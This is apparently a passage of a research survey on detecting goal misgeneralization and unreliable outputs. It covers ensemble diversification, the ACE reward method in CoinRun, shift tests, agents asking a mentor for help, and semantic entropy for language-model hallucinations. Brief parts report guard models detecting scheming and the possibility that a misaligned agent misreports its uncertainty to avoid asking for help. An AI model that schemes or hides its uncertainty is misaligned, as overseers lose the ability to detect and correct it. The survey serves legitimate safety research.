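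A person can sometimes choose between the heads without any new labels. Lee and colleagues mapped the image regions that influenced each head and found that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. But to choose the vehicle head, the person must already know that the vehicle is what matters.

Prior knowledge can also enter through the choice of unlabelled data. In one test, models had to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and many patients with the condition had already been treated with a drain. The drain is a shortcut that fails on untreated patients. Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which they could do only because earlier research had identified this shortcut. For patients without a drain, AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.737, a much smaller gain than on the bird pictures.

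### How different the rules should be

D-BAT looks for a second rule that gives the opposite answer on every unlabelled example, while DivDis looks for one whose answers are statistically independent of the first rule's. Lee and colleagues, who developed DivDis, point out that a network can give the opposite of another's answers while using exactly the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues, who developed D-BAT, reply that two rules with opposite answers have the highest possible mutual information, so DivDis would treat them as not diverse at all.

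The pictures of digits and vehicles show when each objection matters. If the unlabelled pictures pair digits and vehicles at random, the digit rule and the vehicle rule agree on half of them. Their mutual information is then zero, which is ideal for DivDis, but D-BAT would score a rule higher if it also disagreed on the other half. If every unlabelled picture has a mismatched digit and vehicle, the two rules always disagree, which is ideal for D-BAT. But their mutual information is then 1 bit, the maximum, so DivDis penalizes the vehicle rule.

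*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this pattern in independent tests. D-BAT did best when the shortcut was always wrong on the unlabelled data, and DivDis did best when it was right half the time. Away from these conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and adjusting the strength of the diversity term did not make up the loss. If the shortcut was right on all the unlabelled data, both methods did no better than guessing. In CoinRun, unlabelled levels with the coin at the far right would be useless for the same reason.

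Which unlabelled data work best also depends on the network. Benoit and colleagues built a task with two shortcuts, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet tends to learn. They used D-BAT with the same training data but two unlabelled sets. When the unlabelled data always contradicted the fully connected network's shortcut, that network scored 89.2% and the ResNet 56.7%. When the data always contradicted the ResNet's shortcut instead, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%. Someone who doesn't know which shortcut a network has learned therefore can't be sure that a given unlabelled set will expose it.

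Training more networks did not help in these tests. On the bird pictures, one version of D-BAT scored 57.1% whether it trained two networks or five. Larger ensembles helped Teney and colleagues, but they used a different method, and their collages contained four separate features to find.

### Two possible rewards in CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the wall-runner, using an algorithm from the company Aligned AI called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). ACE looks for several reward functions, rather than several classifiers, that would explain the training data.

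They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a simple program that kept moving right with random jumps, because the coin often lay on that program's path. The difference could come from the agent avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

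The ACE agent also started with the ordinary training levels. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. These images, which came without rewards, were its unlabelled data. ACE compared them with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at an image of success under each candidate and chose the one for reaching the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function in place of real rewards.

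| Agent | Levels in which it collected the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin reward | 71.70% |

In the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", "solving" refers to an agent that pursued the coin in one game without receiving rewards in the new levels. The agent turned back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind. It still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, and the score doesn't show whether it missed through lack of skill or because it pursued the wrong goal. The person's choice between two images also supplied one bit of information about the intended reward, and that information accounts for 6.3 of the 12.6 percentage points gained over the standard agent.

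The paper does not explain how the algorithm generates the two candidates, which is the most important step, because the algorithm is proprietary. The test was also favourable because the exploration and the later training both took place in the kind of level used for the final test. Armstrong and colleagues call success in one environment "a good start" and expect the algorithm to work on other problems of this kind.

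### Easy disagreement as a sign of shift

A hospital may only want to know whether new patients differ from a classifier's training data in a way that makes the classifier's predictions unreliable. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) tests for this by measuring how easily a second classifier can learn to disagree with the first.

The Detectron test needs the original training data and a small unlabelled sample of new cases. It trains another classifier of the same design to stay accurate on the training data but disagree with the deployed classifier on the new cases. With n new cases, each disagreement is weighted 1/(n + 1), so accuracy on the training data takes priority. For ten cases, disagreeing on all of them is worth 10/11, less than one correct training example. The test then removes the cases on which the second classifier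 disagrees and trains another on the rest, up to a total of five.

A flexible network can learn to disagree to some extent on any data, so the raw disagreement rate means little by itself. The Detectron therefore runs the same procedure 100 times on samples of familiar data that the classifier has not trained on. It reports a shift only if disagreement on the new cases is higher than in 95% of those runs, which keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

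The table shows how often each method detected a real shift. For the tissue images, the shift was a change of hospital, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 81%. The new photographs were meant to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set, and the heart patients came from different countries. The entropy rows use the entropy of the averaged predictions instead of the disagreement rate.

| Method | Tissue, 10 images | Tissue, 50 images | New photographs, 10 images | Heart patients, 10 cases |
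|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 10% | 13% | 23% | 2% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 14% | 82% | 33% | 13% |
| Best of five other shift tests | 42% | 89% | 24% | 15% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 96% | 37% | 24% |
| Detectron, entropy | 97% | 100% | 35% | 45% |

The tissue results are the clearest evidence that training an ensemble to disagree can reveal problems that disagreement in an ordinary ensemble misses. With 50 images, disagreement in an ordinary ensemble detected the new hospital only 13% of the time, although the classifier made many more errors there. Training for disagreement had a much smaller advantage on the new photographs.

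Ginsberg and colleagues define a shift as harmful if models that do well on the original data are more likely to disagree with one another on the new data. This defines ambiguity, and a classifier can be right on ambiguous cases. In CoinRun, the same test should raise an alarm when the coin moves, provided the network can learn the alternative rule. It would do so whether the agent pursues the coin or runs to the wall.

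The test can also miss a harmful shift if the model is too simple. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is curved, but the model can only represent straight boundaries. The range of lines that fit the training data may be so narrow that every classifier within it gives the same wrong answers on the new cases, and training classifiers to disagree doesn't reveal the shift.

### Disagreement without real doubt

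Pagliardini and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that a strong push to disagree may force the second network into errors if the first works well on the unlabelled data. They chose values of α between 1 and one millionth, depending on the dataset and network. For the tissue images, which resemble the training images, they used a large network, and the smallest value worked best.

Large networks can also satisfy the objective with a new shortcut. If the unlabelled pictures are easy to tell apart from the training pictures, the second network can learn to recognize them and reverse the first network's answer on them. Pagliardini and colleagues say that D-BAT fails when this is easier than learning another useful feature. For example, if the unlabelled CoinRun levels all had a new background, the second network could learn "go right, unless the background is new" and ignore the coin,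 as the first one does.

In an extreme case of this, Ginsberg and colleagues found that large networks trained for too long learned to disagree on every new example, even when the data had not shifted. They recommend stopping training while disagreement on familiar data is around 50%. Comparing disagreement on new and familiar data then corrects for disagreement that training would have produced anyway. D-BAT and DivDis don't make this comparison, so a high disagreement rate from them is weaker evidence of real ambiguity.

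Diversity doesn't guarantee that any of the rules is good either. Suppose there are two unlabelled pictures, both of cars. Three networks could answer "truck, truck", "truck, car" and "car, truck". Every pair of networks disagrees on at least one picture, yet no network gets more than one right. Benoit and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any number of unlabelled examples, even with almost twice as many networks as examples. The methods do better in practice because training favours rules that the network learns easily. Their success therefore depends on the same built-in biases that produced the shortcut. In Benoit and colleagues' tests, switching from the best network design to the second-best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.

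### Larger datasets and language models

Suitable unlabelled data become harder to find as datasets grow. ImageNet covers so many objects and settings that it is unclear what data would contradict the shortcuts networks learn from it. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) instead encourages networks to disagree on the training examples that are hardest for them. This removes the need for a second dataset, but it probably would not help in the original CoinRun levels, because even the hardest levels have the coin at the far right.

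Some recent work on large models seeks diversity through the training data instead of a disagreement penalty. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) combines a large model and a small one to detect false statements by models that process images and text. The researchers trained the small model on about 67,500 extra labelled examples generated by the large one, to try to make the two models' errors differ. They argue that the models can still disagree usefully despite this training.

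However, more varied training data do not reliably lead to better rules. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which flag harmful or misaligned behaviour in conversations with language models. Training them on more kinds of safety data consistently helped them detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. For some other kinds of failure absent from the training data, it made no difference or made detection worse.

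## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal

Games make it easy to test whether an agent becomes less certain when it pursues the wrong goal, because researchers can move a coin or swap an object and then watch where the agent goes. In some experiments, the agent can also ask a mentor for help when its uncertainty crosses a threshold, so researchers can tell from the number of coins it collects whether it asked in time.

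### Consistent choices between unfamiliar objects

Brown and Young tested whether agents have any stable goals outside their training conditions. Their maze experiment recorded which of two objects an agent reached first. It included 108 agents trained to seek one kind of object at a time. Twelve had a single stage of training, and the other 96 started as copies of these and had a second stage with its own target. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 kinds of object, some with a colour or shape that no agent had met in training. None of the 108 agents had ever needed to choose between two objects, so they could have wandered about or gone for a different one each time.

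To measure consistency, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using a method that also rates chess players. If two objects have scores a and b, the probability that the agent reaches the first one before the second is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

For example, if an agent prefers a cross to a ring 73% of the time and a ring to a diamond 73% of the time, it should prefer the cross to the diamond 88% of the time. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers the cross to the ring, the ring to the diamond, and the diamond to the cross.

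Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the misses may be pairs where an agent had almost no preference, because the test counts a 51% preference the same as a 99% one.

The preferences also reflected the agents' training. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents still favoured features of their first target after a second stage in which those features no longer earned a reward. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to favour it more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

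Repeated runs of such an agent will therefore rarely expose a wrong preference. It is less clear whether an ensemble would help, because Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They also built a model that predicts preferences from a description of the training alone. It uses the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents in a larger set, some of which were trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. This would hardly be possible if preferences depended mainly on the seed, so ensemble members with the same training would probably share many preferences. However, all the agents had the same network design and learning algorithm, and their mazes were simple.

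### Asking for help at the wall

An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal can still become less certain when it should act differently. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a wall-runner trained on the original CoinRun levels. They paired it with a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins, and ran the pair on 1,000 such levels. At each time step, a rule determined whether the wall-runner asked for help. If it did, the mentor chose one action before control returned to the wall-runner.

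Almost any rule collects more coins if it asks more often, so Trinh and colleagues compared rules that asked on the same share of time steps. They first tried five measures of how uncertain the wall-runner was about its next action. The agent's network gives each possible action a raw score, converts the scores to probabilities and draws an action from them. The measures were:

- the highest probability
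- the highest raw score
- the probability of the action drawn
- the raw score of the action drawn
- the entropy of the probabilities.

The thresholds came from the wall-runner's behaviour on ordinary levels. One rule, for instance, triggered a request for help whenever the highest probability fell below the 20th percentile of its values across time steps on those levels.

All five measures led to more coins than the wall-runner collected alone, and none did significantly better than the others. But a threshold set to trigger on 20% of ordinary time steps also triggered on very nearly 20% of time steps on the new levels, and other percentages held up similarly. If moving the coin had made the agent more uncertain overall, the threshold would have triggered more often. The comparison is not exact, because the mentor's actions affect which situations the agent meets next, but it gives no sign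 of a general rise in uncertainty.

The requests were also poorly timed. The agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. The same behaviour could arise without any such expectation. In training, the level ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the agent had little practice in what to do if it remained at the wall.

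They then tried to detect the unusual levels directly with Deep SVDD, a method that learns to map ordinary observations into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. One version used the game image, and the other used the wall-runner's internal features, taken from the next-to-last layer of its network. The internal-feature version clearly beat the five action-based measures, while the image version beat them only slightly, perhaps because the coin covers few pixels and its position is hard to detect in the image.

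None of these methods did better than asking for help at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every time step collected significantly more coins than agents using the action-based measures, and about as many as agents using Deep SVDD. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the mentor has a chance to steer the agent to the coin before the agent passes it. Deep SVDD with internal features also triggered requests throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin.

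In its summary of the paper (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI answers "mostly yes" to whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization, but notes substantial weaknesses. That answer is reasonable for help from a mentor, but it does not extend to using uncertainty to detect a wrong goal, because requests for help that ignored uncertainty worked at least as well.

### Good timing without seeing the coin

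To see how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two policies on levels with moved coins. At each step, the policies chose only whether to use the wall-runner's action or the mentor's. They serve as upper bounds, not practical methods, because they learn from the new levels and their rewards. One received the game image, and the other the wall-runner's internal features. Both did far better than every other method, and also better than the mentor playing alone.

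| Input to the policy | Requests for help when the coin was present | Requests for help when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Wall-runner's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy given the image consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The policy given internal features ignored the coin's position and tended to ask for help near ledges. Many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges, where the wall-runner sometimes jumped over them, so it made sense to let the mentor choose the jump there.

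From this, Trinh and colleagues conclude that the wall-runner's internal state does not seem to represent the coin. When the coin is always at the end of the level, a network that can always find the end gains little from tracking the coin. If they are right, no calculation based on that internal state can detect that the coin has moved. This would include the entropy of the actions as well as Deep SVDD, because the network computes its action probabilities from the same internal state.

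The evidence is indirect, however, and the features may contain a weak trace of the coin that was harder to learn from than the ledges. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to predict the coin's position from the features, and possibly from earlier layers of the network, which may contain information that later layers discard.

The ledge policy also shows a problem with using coins to measure detection, because it scored very well without responding to the one thing that had changed. A rule that collects many coins may therefore have learned where help is useful in CoinRun, and might fail in a game where the intended goal is less often near a difficult jump.

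### When the mentor keeps control

In these experiments, a single request for help at the far wall achieved little, because the mentor could take only one step back towards the coin before the wall-runner took over and would probably head right again. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) in which the first request gives the mentor control for the rest of the level. Plaut, who worked on both studies, is most interested in high-stakes uses, where a mentor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty.

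Two simple methods did best in the follow-up. One asked for help when the highest action probability fell below a threshold, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every time step. An ensemble method and Deep SVDD did not beat a baseline that asked at random. The follow-up is the most direct test so far of whether an ensemble can detect goal misgeneralization. The ensemble would be expected to fail if all its members had learned to run to the wall, but Plaut's account does not include how often they disagreed, so it may have failed for another reason.

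The two studies use "random" for different rules. In the 2024 study, it means asking for help with a fixed probability at every time step. The 2026 study calls that rule a heuristic, and its random baseline decides only once, at the start of each level, whether the mentor will play. The fixed-probability rule was among the best practical methods in both studies. The highest action probability, however, did worse than that rule in 2024 but was also among the best in 2026.

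Asking with a fixed probability at every step amounts to waiting, because a request becomes more likely the longer a level lasts. To see why this helps, imagine that the wall-runner happens to run into the coin in 80% of levels, after 50 steps. In the other 20% it misses the coin and remains at the wall until time runs out at 500 steps. If it asks with probability 0.005 at each step, the chance of at least one request within n steps is

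1 − 0.995ⁿ,

which is 22% for 50 steps and 92% for 500. The table assumes that the mentor gets the coin 95% of the time, whenever it takes over.

| Rule | Levels with a request | Levels in which the pair gets the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0% | 80% |
| Decide at random at the start of the level | 36% | 85% |
| Ask with probability 0.005 at every step | 36% | 97% |
| Ask in exactly the levels the wall-runner would fail | 20% | 99% |
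| Always ask | 100% | 95% |

With the same number of requests, waiting gains 17 percentage points over never asking, while deciding at the start gains only 5. About half of the waiting rule's requests fall in levels that the wall-runner would have failed, compared with a fifth of the baseline's. The waiting rule uses no information about the coin, the image or the agent's confidence. The table also shows how a good rule can beat the mentor by not requesting help in levels where the wall-runner would succeed anyway.

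The new protocol may similarly explain why action probabilities gave a better result. If the agent's confidence still drops mainly at the far wall, the agent now asks for help while the mentor has time to go back for the coin, and the mentor then keeps control. A request that was nearly useless in 2024 can therefore let the mentor complete the level. The agent's uncertainty would still fail to detect the moved coin, but it would show that the agent had reached its own goal and the level had not ended.

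The unaided agent also seems to have been fairly successful in the follow-up. A coin is worth 10 points and the average returns in Plaut's graph lie between about 8 and 10, so the agent apparently got most of the coins. The standard agent in the test of ACE, the method that proposed two candidate rewards, got only 59% of them. With so many accidental successes, average return is a crude measure of whether a method detects the wrong goal.

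Plaut suspects that established detection methods fail here because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those in most research on unfamiliar inputs, which often uses whole images from a different source. Plaut's proofs about when to consult a mentor assume that the agent can compute exactly how much a new situation differs from earlier ones, an assumption Plaut calls unrealistic.

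### Nineteen environments without a moved goal

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested requests for help more widely, using a benchmark called YRC-Bench. It has 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 Procgen games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. At every step, the system can hand control to a mentor or take it back. CoinRun is one of the games, but the agent trains on easy levels and is tested on hard ones, and the coin is not moved to a random place. The benchmark therefore measures how well the methods handle distribution shift in general, and many of the agent's errors may come from lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

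The score includes a penalty for using the mentor. For each step the mentor controls, the system loses α times the mentor's average reward per step. If α is 0, there is no penalty, and if α is 1, a system that always uses the mentor scores about zero. Danesh and colleagues calculated the results for several values of α and combined them into one figure.

Someone still has to choose a threshold before the agent enters the new environment. Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation on the training levels, using a deliberately undertrained agent as the struggling agent and the fully trained agent as the mentor, and chose the threshold that worked best. This method requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do after the shift, and they left out environments where they could not make the simulation realistic enough.

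The benchmark covers 23 methods, counting each combination of inputs as a separate method, and none was best in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, was among the strongest methods. Rules based on the agent's action probabilities or raw scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. None of the 23 methods was an ensemble, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the ensemble's poor result in CoinRun is typical.

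In three environments, simple methods came close to the upper bound, again set by policies trained in the test environment. One was a grid world where the agent must cross a gap in a field of lava. Danesh and colleagues think the lethal lava cleanly separates the steps where the agent is confident from those where it is not. An agent trained near lava had reason to learn about it, but the agent that ran to the wall had no reason to learn about the coin as something separate from the wall. Uncertainty estimates could therefore work well for dangers that resemble those in training and still miss a wrong goal.

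The robot tasks were much harder. When the robot had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the best practical method scored 0.73, while even the weakest upper-bound policy scored 0.83. The gap was larger in each of the other four robot tasks.

Danesh and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing one part of each system at a time. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test environment made little difference in most cases, although CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. Replacing the threshold rules with neural networks trained in the test environment produced substantial gains in 10 environments. A better threshold would usually not be enough, then, because comparing one score with one cut-off is too simple a rule for deciding when to ask.

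The upper-bound policies also did better in 15 of the 19 environments when they received the raw observations than when they received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This agrees with the CoinRun result, although the difference was small in the grid worlds, whose observations are simple. An agent trained to act alone seems to learn little that can easily be used to tell when it needs help. A separate monitor with its own view of the environment may have an advantage, but it also needs a way to learn which changes matter.

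### If reaching the wrong goal does harm

Plaut points out that the waiting rule works only because running to the wall in CoinRun wastes time but does no damage. In the invented example, the rule triggered most of its useful requests after the agent had reached the wall. If the wall killed the agent at step 50, the rule would have triggered requests by then in only 22% of levels, at the same rate whether or not the agent was about to fail. The pair would get the coin in 83% of levels, the same as if requests were made at the start of a randomly chosen 22% of levels, so waiting would have no advantage.

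The rule based on the highest action probability has the same weakness if the agent loses confidence only when it reaches the wall. Plaut proposes testing this by changing CoinRun so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. The success of the two best methods shows that a mentor can repair a harmless mistake, but nobody has yet run the experiment that would test whether the agent's uncertainty can prevent a harmful one.

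In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, pursuing the wrong goal does reduce the agent's reward. They replaced the expert that led their agent around the coloured spheres with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than a policy that acted at random. Google DeepMind (2022), where the researchers worked, notes that the agent kept following it even though it could observe its negative rewards.

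A waiting rule would eventually call for help in this game, but the agent would lose more points with every wrong sphere until then. A monitor that watched the rewards could raise an alarm after the first few penalties. It would test results rather than uncertainty, and it would need a reward signal that measures the intended goal after training. In CoinRun, such a signal would show only that the coin had not yet been collected.

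Attempts to prevent the wrong goal from developing also depend on a reward signal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies training that minimizes the largest expected regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. An agent that ignores the coin has the highest possible regret on a level where the coin has been moved. But if only one training level in a thousand is like this, the agent loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so ordinary training may not correct the mistake.

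The paper proves that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the policy that minimizes the largest regret. They also need levels where the two goals require different behavior, and the original CoinRun training set has none.

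The evidence on asking for help is still narrow. The detailed results on goal misgeneralization come from CoinRun, and an overlapping group of researchers produced both CoinRun studies and the wider benchmark. Plaut knows of no demonstration of goal misgeneralization outside video games and no systematic study of it in language models. However, the case in which the language model Gopher output a request for the value of 6 seems to be a demonstration outside video games.

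Plaut also accepts that a misaligned agent might misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking for help, and therefore intends the approach as part of training, to make an agent uncertain about its true objective, not to catch a misaligned agent already in use. The wall-runner was not rewarded in training for hiding its uncertainty, but its action probabilities still gave little warning before it passed the coin.

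## Asking a language model the same question many times

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it samples each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so there is no need to train a second model to get a second answer. If ten answers contradict one another, most of them are probably wrong. But answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing, as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" do. Semantic entropy therefore measures how many different meanings appear among the answers.

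### From ten answers to one score

The standard version comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Another language model judges the entailment.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, treating each group's share of the answers as its probability.

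Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 4, 3 and 3. Then

H = −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.53 + 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.57 bits.

The entropy of ten answers is highest, at log₂ 10 or 3.32 bits, when no two have the same meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum so that scores based on different numbers of answers are comparable. The result here is 0.47.

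Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten. All the answers fall into one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is H = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. Ten answers of "Canberra", the correct answer, would also give 0.

The main version of Farquhar and colleagues' method weights the groups by the probabilities of the answers in them. Counting the answers instead, as above, worked about as well and needs only their text. But the grouping step can cause false alarms. One model, asked when a television service was launched, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. A full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and indicated uncertainty where there was hardly any.

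### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect "confabulations", their term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. The error is random in their example, where a model sometimes names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly and sometimes gives a similar but wrong protein variant.

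The experiments covered six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. AUROC measures how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. A method called P(True), which shows the model its own answer and uses the probability it gives to the answer being true, averaged 0.698.

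The test counted every wrong answer, including those that a model repeats each time. A trained classifier can learn to recognize repeated errors, but it still did worse than semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that arbitrary errors were one of the main kinds. This evidence is indirect, and the classifier may have missed many repeated errors that a better one would have found, because it was simple and had only 400 training questions per set.

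The paper states that its method does not address errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a common misconception, because training rewarded misleading answers, or because its reasoning fails systematically. It argues that these are separate mechanisms that need separate treatment, even though the resulting errors look alike.

### Errors that stay the same

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that semantic entropy leaves out. They took a model's answer under greedy decoding, where it always picks the most probable token, and then sampled 15 more. They called an error "self-consistent" if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning.

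Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of errors as models improve.

To compare detection methods, Tan and colleagues built one test set in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent and another in which none were. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two question sets.

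| Method | What it needs | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities for its own answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | The model's probability that its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the other question set | The model's internal activations and labelled answers | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
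| The same classifier combined with one for a second model | Both models' activations and labelled answers | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy fell from the best of the untrained methods to chance level or worse, partly because Tan and colleagues kept only errors that the model repeated without variation. Some of the right answers did vary, so semantic entropy tends to rate those as more likely to be wrong than the errors. The drop for the other methods is more informative, because the selection did not use their scores.

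Whether an error counts as self-consistent also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours the most probable token. Suppose a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right answer 0.2. At temperature 1, the chance that 15 samples are all wrong is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, where the right answer's probability falls to

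0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.059,

and the chance of 15 wrong answers rises to 40%. Some of their self-consistent errors may therefore be less consistent than they appear.

### How often unanimous answers are wrong

A user who sees only that all the answers agree needs to know how often such answers are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half are wrong in some datasets, but this is the high end of a wide range. The paper's precision figures for a score that is always zero suggest that about 44% of unanimous sets of answers were wrong for Qwen3-8B on Chinese questions, and about 14% for a larger model, ERNIE-21B-A3B, on English trivia.

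Unanimous answers can also be common. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), 40% of questions produced a single group of answers when the researchers grouped answers by shared words, and 79% did when they grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The share depends heavily on the grouping method, but with either method, semantic entropy would be zero or close to it on many questions.

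Raising the temperature is an obvious remedy. In a smaller test of 50 questions with five answers each, raising it from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the share of unanimous sets from 62% to 38%. It is unclear how much this helps, because a higher temperature makes right answers vary more as well as wrong ones.

The uniformity probably comes partly from the training that makes models follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite evidence that each stage of this training further reduces the diversity of a model's output. In one of their examples, GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. This repetition can't be a sign of knowledge, because no number is more correct than another.

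### Signals that don't rely on disagreement

If the answers don't vary, a detector needs another signal. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* points out that token probabilities could in principle catch a repeated error, because a model might give a low probability to an answer it produces every time. This can happen when a long answer has many possible wordings with the same meaning, each of them improbable. However, this signal was weak in Tan and colleagues' tests.

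Ma and colleagues use the numbers from which a model calculates its probabilities. For each possible next token, the network produces a raw score z, called a logit, and the probability of a token is

e^z / (sum of e^z over all tokens).

With two possible tokens, logits of 12 and 8 give probabilities of 98% and 2%, and so do logits of 4 and 0. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so they don't show the logits' overall size. Ma and colleagues expect logits to be larger on familiar inputs, as earlier research found for other networks. Their score, semantic energy, is the average negative logit of the tokens in a group of answers with the same meaning, so higher logits mean lower uncertainty.

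On unanimous sets, semantic energy had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, while semantic entropy is always zero and so has an AUROC of exactly 0.50. On all questions together, semantic energy improved AUROC by 3 to 6 percentage points. The gain is modest, and the method needs access to the logits, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. It also depends on a pattern that training does not guarantee. The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves those unchanged, so training does not fix how large the logits should be.

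Ma and colleagues say that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty and that energy adds the epistemic part. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors that semantic entropy detects to a lack of knowledge, which would make them epistemic. A model whose training data lacked a fact may guess differently each time or repeat the same guess, and both are due to ignorance. The aleatoric label fits how the answers are produced, by random draws from one fixed model, but not why the model is unsure.

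### Reading the model's activations

A more promising approach uses a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell right answers from wrong ones. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total to a probability.

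One experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer with a common misconception. Semantic entropy, calculated from five answers per question, reached an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77–0.92 for the probes. Entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

The probes had no such lead on ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA and between 0.93 and 0.95 on three standard question sets, while a classifier based on activations scored 0.93 on TruthfulQA and between 0.91 and 0.97 on the others. Activations were therefore most useful for detecting confident errors.

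Cho and colleagues also tested whether the activations they found affect what the model writes. They took the direction a probe had learned and added it to Qwen2-7B's activations, or subtracted it, while the model generated answers. The error rate moved between 52% and 61%, while adding or subtracting random directions hardly changed it. The rest of the network therefore uses this information.

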